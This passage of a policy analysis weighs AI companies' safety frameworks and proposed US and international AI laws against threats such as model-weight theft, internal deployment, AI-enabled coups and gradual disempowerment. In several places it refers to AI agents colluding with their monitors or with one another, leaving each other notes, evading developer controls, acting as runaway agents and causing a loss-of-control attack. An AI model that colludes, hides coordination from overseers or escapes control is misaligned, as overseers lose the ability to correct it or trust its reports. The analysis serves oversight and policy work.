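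Competition explains weak security against theft and the rush to use new models internally well. It also helps explain the lack of commitments on gradual disempowerment, since a developer that refused to sell automation would lose customers to one that didn't. But it doesn't explain the lack of safeguards against coups well, because a company that banned training models to be secretly loyal to its chief executive would lose few customers and might attract some.

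### Where neglect explains more

Neglect is the likelier explanation when a company could close a gap alone and cheaply, without helping a rival or exposing a secret. Several of the gaps fit this description:

- OpenAI names collusion between models and their monitors as a possible problem, but has not promised to test for it in groups of its own models.
- Anthropic has no rule that a board member must receive reports about the chief executive.
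- If a model could survive and spread on its own, OpenAI's framework suggests making this a tracked category but doesn't say which safeguards would follow. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for it.

OpenAI was also slow to prepare for a danger it had named. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached a "Critical" level. It was still using the 2025 framework when it designated Astra "Critical" on 1 September 2026. Competition may have left its staff little time to write the update, but OpenAI had foreseen the need for one more than 16 months earlier.

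Companies' frameworks may share omissions partly because companies copy one another. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but if the first company leaves out a threat, the others can easily leave it out too.

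Companies could argue that safety staff have limited time and that biological weapons and cyberattacks are more urgent. That is a good reason not to start a large research programme on every threat, but a weak reason for not deciding who should receive a complaint about the chief executive, because a board might be able to settle that in one meeting.

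## Which proposals would close the gaps?

Three proposed US laws would greatly strengthen outside checks on AI companies. At least one would treat the theft of model weights as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The three laws would do less about collusion between agents, and very little about AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment. None has passed, and the international proposals have not gone beyond talks and principles.

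Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to news releases carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

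The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control that month, which may help. But only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, and President Trump could veto any of the bills. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation.

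| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Threats it would reach, under the four tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Internal use: named, assessed and checked; the action depends on standards that the government has yet to write |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Dangerous models awaiting release: assessed, checked, and blocked without approval |
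| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Revised in November | Theft: named as an incident. Internal use: named, with a yearly audit of the company's own rules |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | Loss of control: named, with independent checks proposed |
| UN global framework | Call for agreement within a year | No particular threat named; independent oversight proposed |
| US–China talks | Dialogue and incident channel announced | Loss of control: named |

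### Rules that follow the company

Legislators could impose duties on any company that spends enough on AI, even before it releases a model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly does this. Its main duties would apply to developers that, over three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. California's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the July text would reach more companies that spend heavily but earn little.

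A company that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape both, although such a company is the most likely to keep its models to itself. Dropping the revenue condition would fix this. The July text also lets officials raise its computing power threshold but not lower it. If better methods could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

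Under the July text, developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. SAFE goes much further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The evaluators would see a model before staff started using it, whereas California may not hear of it for about 90 days.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI research directly. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

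Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because an evaluator can count the chips a company uses for autonomous research, while even the company may struggle to tell how much AI has sped up its work. California state senators proposed a blunter approach on 7 December, when they introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

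SAFE's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Eighteen months before December 2026, Anthropic had only just released Claude Opus 4. By November 2026, it had declared its threshold for automated research met.

### Who should do the checking?

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, or whether the policy is good enough. Anthropic already pays for the first kind of check roughly once a year. The July FRONTIER text requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor for this check each year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also have a licensed "independent verification organization" assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

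A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but it may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of to avoid blame later.

The July text is weaker on what counts as adequate protection. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a company expects its model to produce $200 billion of benefits and sees a 2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Few people would accept a 2% chance of disaster from a nuclear plant. A company could also make a riskier model pass by raising its estimate of the benefits.

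People disagree about whether verifiers should be private. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet. Testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The piece argues that licensing would create a market and draw money and talent into the field.

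The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), responding to a similar plan from OpenAI, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to do it. It also warns that the strength of any such check depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Government testing seems better for the most sensitive work, such as tests of hacking ability and of models that a company uses only internally. Few people would need access, and the evaluators would not depend on the company for business. Private groups could develop new tests and check the government's conclusions. OpenAI's agreement in November to host four outside organisations shows that evaluators can work inside a company. But the agreement was voluntary. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving,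 Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies.

Internal audit would be quicker to set up. Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues follow the rules, and they report to the board as well as to management. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have them. At an AI company, they could test whether staff know when to stop a dangerous experiment. OpenAI's staff did not stop one in June. Internal auditors could also receive complaints about the chief executive and pass them straight to the board. The July FRONTIER text calls only for "internal governance practices" of the company's choosing. Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs, so they would work best alongside outside auditors who could read their reports.

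### Approval and liability

MONITOR would require a licence for advanced models and approval before their release. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. A written rule would be an improvement because a company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal. But approval before release does little about a model that a company never intends to release.

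Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in California's law. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

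The word "imminent" is the main problem with this draft. A model that could help automate AI research might be very dangerous without posing an immediate threat. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible", and a narrow power does have the advantage of being harder for officials to abuse.

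Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This would help with runaway agents, but OpenAI's experience in September suggests that deciding to use a switch can take much longer than the shutdown itself. A kill switch also doesn't work on a stolen copy.

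SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the standard of liability, Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to claim compensation from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had been careless. The rule might also cover some price collusion. Competition law generally requires an agreement, but if pricing agents kept prices high without any instruction to do so, customers could argue that this was an unintended action against them. The rule would not cover a coup in which the models did exactly what their users wanted.

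Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. It would save money by not buying a $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either. Liability therefore has to supplement rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

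### Incidents and stolen weights

The July FRONTIER text would fix the worst flaw in California's definition of a critical safety incident. Its own definition covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control.

The July text would also cover some cyberattacks that California's definition of catastrophic risk misses because a person directs them. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list, so it could cover a gang that used a model to write malicious software and then directed the attack.

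Preventing the theft of model weights is harder. The July text directs the regulator to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how companies secure their weights, so officials could in principle demand protection at RAND's SL4. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so officials would have less room to do so. SAFE's government-set standards could include an SL4 requirement.

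Companies would benefit most from incident reports if they could read one another's. A regulator could remove trade secrets from a report and send a warning to every developer within days, as aviation authorities do when they find a dangerous fault in an aircraft. If the industry had received such a warning in May about agents leaving one another notes, other companies could have searched their own test systems before July.

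### Testing groups and measuring influence

Schiff wrote in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But the July FRONTIER text asks developers to assess whether "each model" has a dangerous capability, so a company could comply without testing models as a group. SAFE's evaluators could fill this gap if the government's standards required group tests.

Evaluators could start by testing the companies' own monitors, planting known violations in one model's work and counting how many another model reports. They would need many trials to find rare behaviour. If agents collude in one in 1,000 independent trials, evaluators need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To test agents from different companies, the regulator would have to run the test itself or make the developers cooperate.

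Proposals to measure human influence are much less developed. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. bill that has not passed, lists risks to civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" in its opening. But in the Senate text, the examples it gives for the later report to Congress are AI abilities and behaviours, including scheming, self-replication and automated AI development. The bill therefore comes close to naming gradual disempowerment but does not clearly require anyone to assess it.

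Governments could start with figures they already have, such as workers' share of national income and of tax revenue. They could also record which public decisions AI drafts and how often officials change them. Auditors could plant some bad recommendations among the drafts to see whether officials catch them. A legislature could agree in advance to hold a formal review if the figures worsened for several years. Otherwise, the figures would only document the loss. Because officials might make trivial edits to AI drafts to improve the figures and avoid a review, how often they catch the planted errors would be more informative than how often they change drafts.

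### International proposals

Most international texts so far lack the support of the United States, China or both. Britain hopes to change this during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would address internal use if they applied before release. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so the easiest way to get everyone to sign would be to make the text vague.

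On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN framework could include countries with no frontier developer, which could lose a great deal from gradual disempowerment and have little influence over it. Reaching agreement would probably take longer than a year, and the countries that matter most could decline to join.

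The talks between the United States and China could do the most to reduce model theft and racing, since neither country will slow down for long if it expects the other to steal its models or overtake it. In September the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After the leaders met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. So far, only the incident channel could soon change what either government does.

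### Would new laws do more harm than good?

Rules cost money and delay useful models. If approval takes three months, hospitals and software defenders must wait that long for a better tool, while a thief or a less careful foreign developer does not have to wait. The cost per company seems tolerable because the proposed laws are aimed at the few companies that spend billions. The delay matters more, but officials could shorten it by testing models during development, so that a decision is nearly ready when training ends.

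Inspectors would also learn secrets that spies want. RAND's experts already doubt that companies can keep out the most capable states, and every evaluator with access is another person spies could bribe or deceive. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces the risk, because they needn't take copies away. But a regulator that collected detailed reports from every developer in one place would be an especially attractive target, and would need security as good as the developers' own.

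A harder objection to answer is that lawmakers would be writing rules before anyone can measure the danger. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, warns in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". This is a good argument against putting particular test scores into a statute, but a weak one against requiring a company to admit inspectors or report a theft, since neither depends on a precise measure of risk. The July FRONTIER text sensibly addresses the problem by making the regulator review its requirements for frameworks every year.

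A related view is that companies can improve voluntary frameworks faster than legislators can improve laws. OpenAI widened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and Congress could not have required that so quickly. But companies can abandon a rule just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. A law that fixed who checks and who must be told, but let companies improve their methods, would preserve most of that speed.

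Federal law could also make matters worse by displacing state law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws in September. Companies reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if a weak federal law replaced California's, officials could lose the only regular reports they now receive about internal models. None of the three latest bills overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

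### Threats that no listed proposal reaches

No listed proposal would stop a government from using AI to seize power. The July FRONTIER text excludes lawful federal activity, as California's law does, and a president could instruct a regulator in the Commerce Department not to investigate. Powers to block models might even help such a president get sole access to the best ones. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring officials to justify each order to a court and to a committee that includes the opposition. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", which would protect companies but would not necessarily reveal what the government was doing with a model. Evaluators inside a company would have a better chance of catching a chief executive who tried to seize power, if they could inspect training data and logs of internal use.

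Gradual disempowerment would also remain uncovered. The July FRONTIER text copies California's "single incident" wording. SAFE's liability rule covers unintended acts, but a company that replaces its staff with AI does so intentionally. SAFE's human oversight requirement could keep people involved in AI research, but the losses Kulveit and colleagues describe would occur mostly in other industries and in government.

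Collusion between agents from different companies is the other clear omission. SAFE's evaluators could look for it, and its liability rule might compensate some victims, but none of the listed proposals clearly requires anyone to test such agents together.
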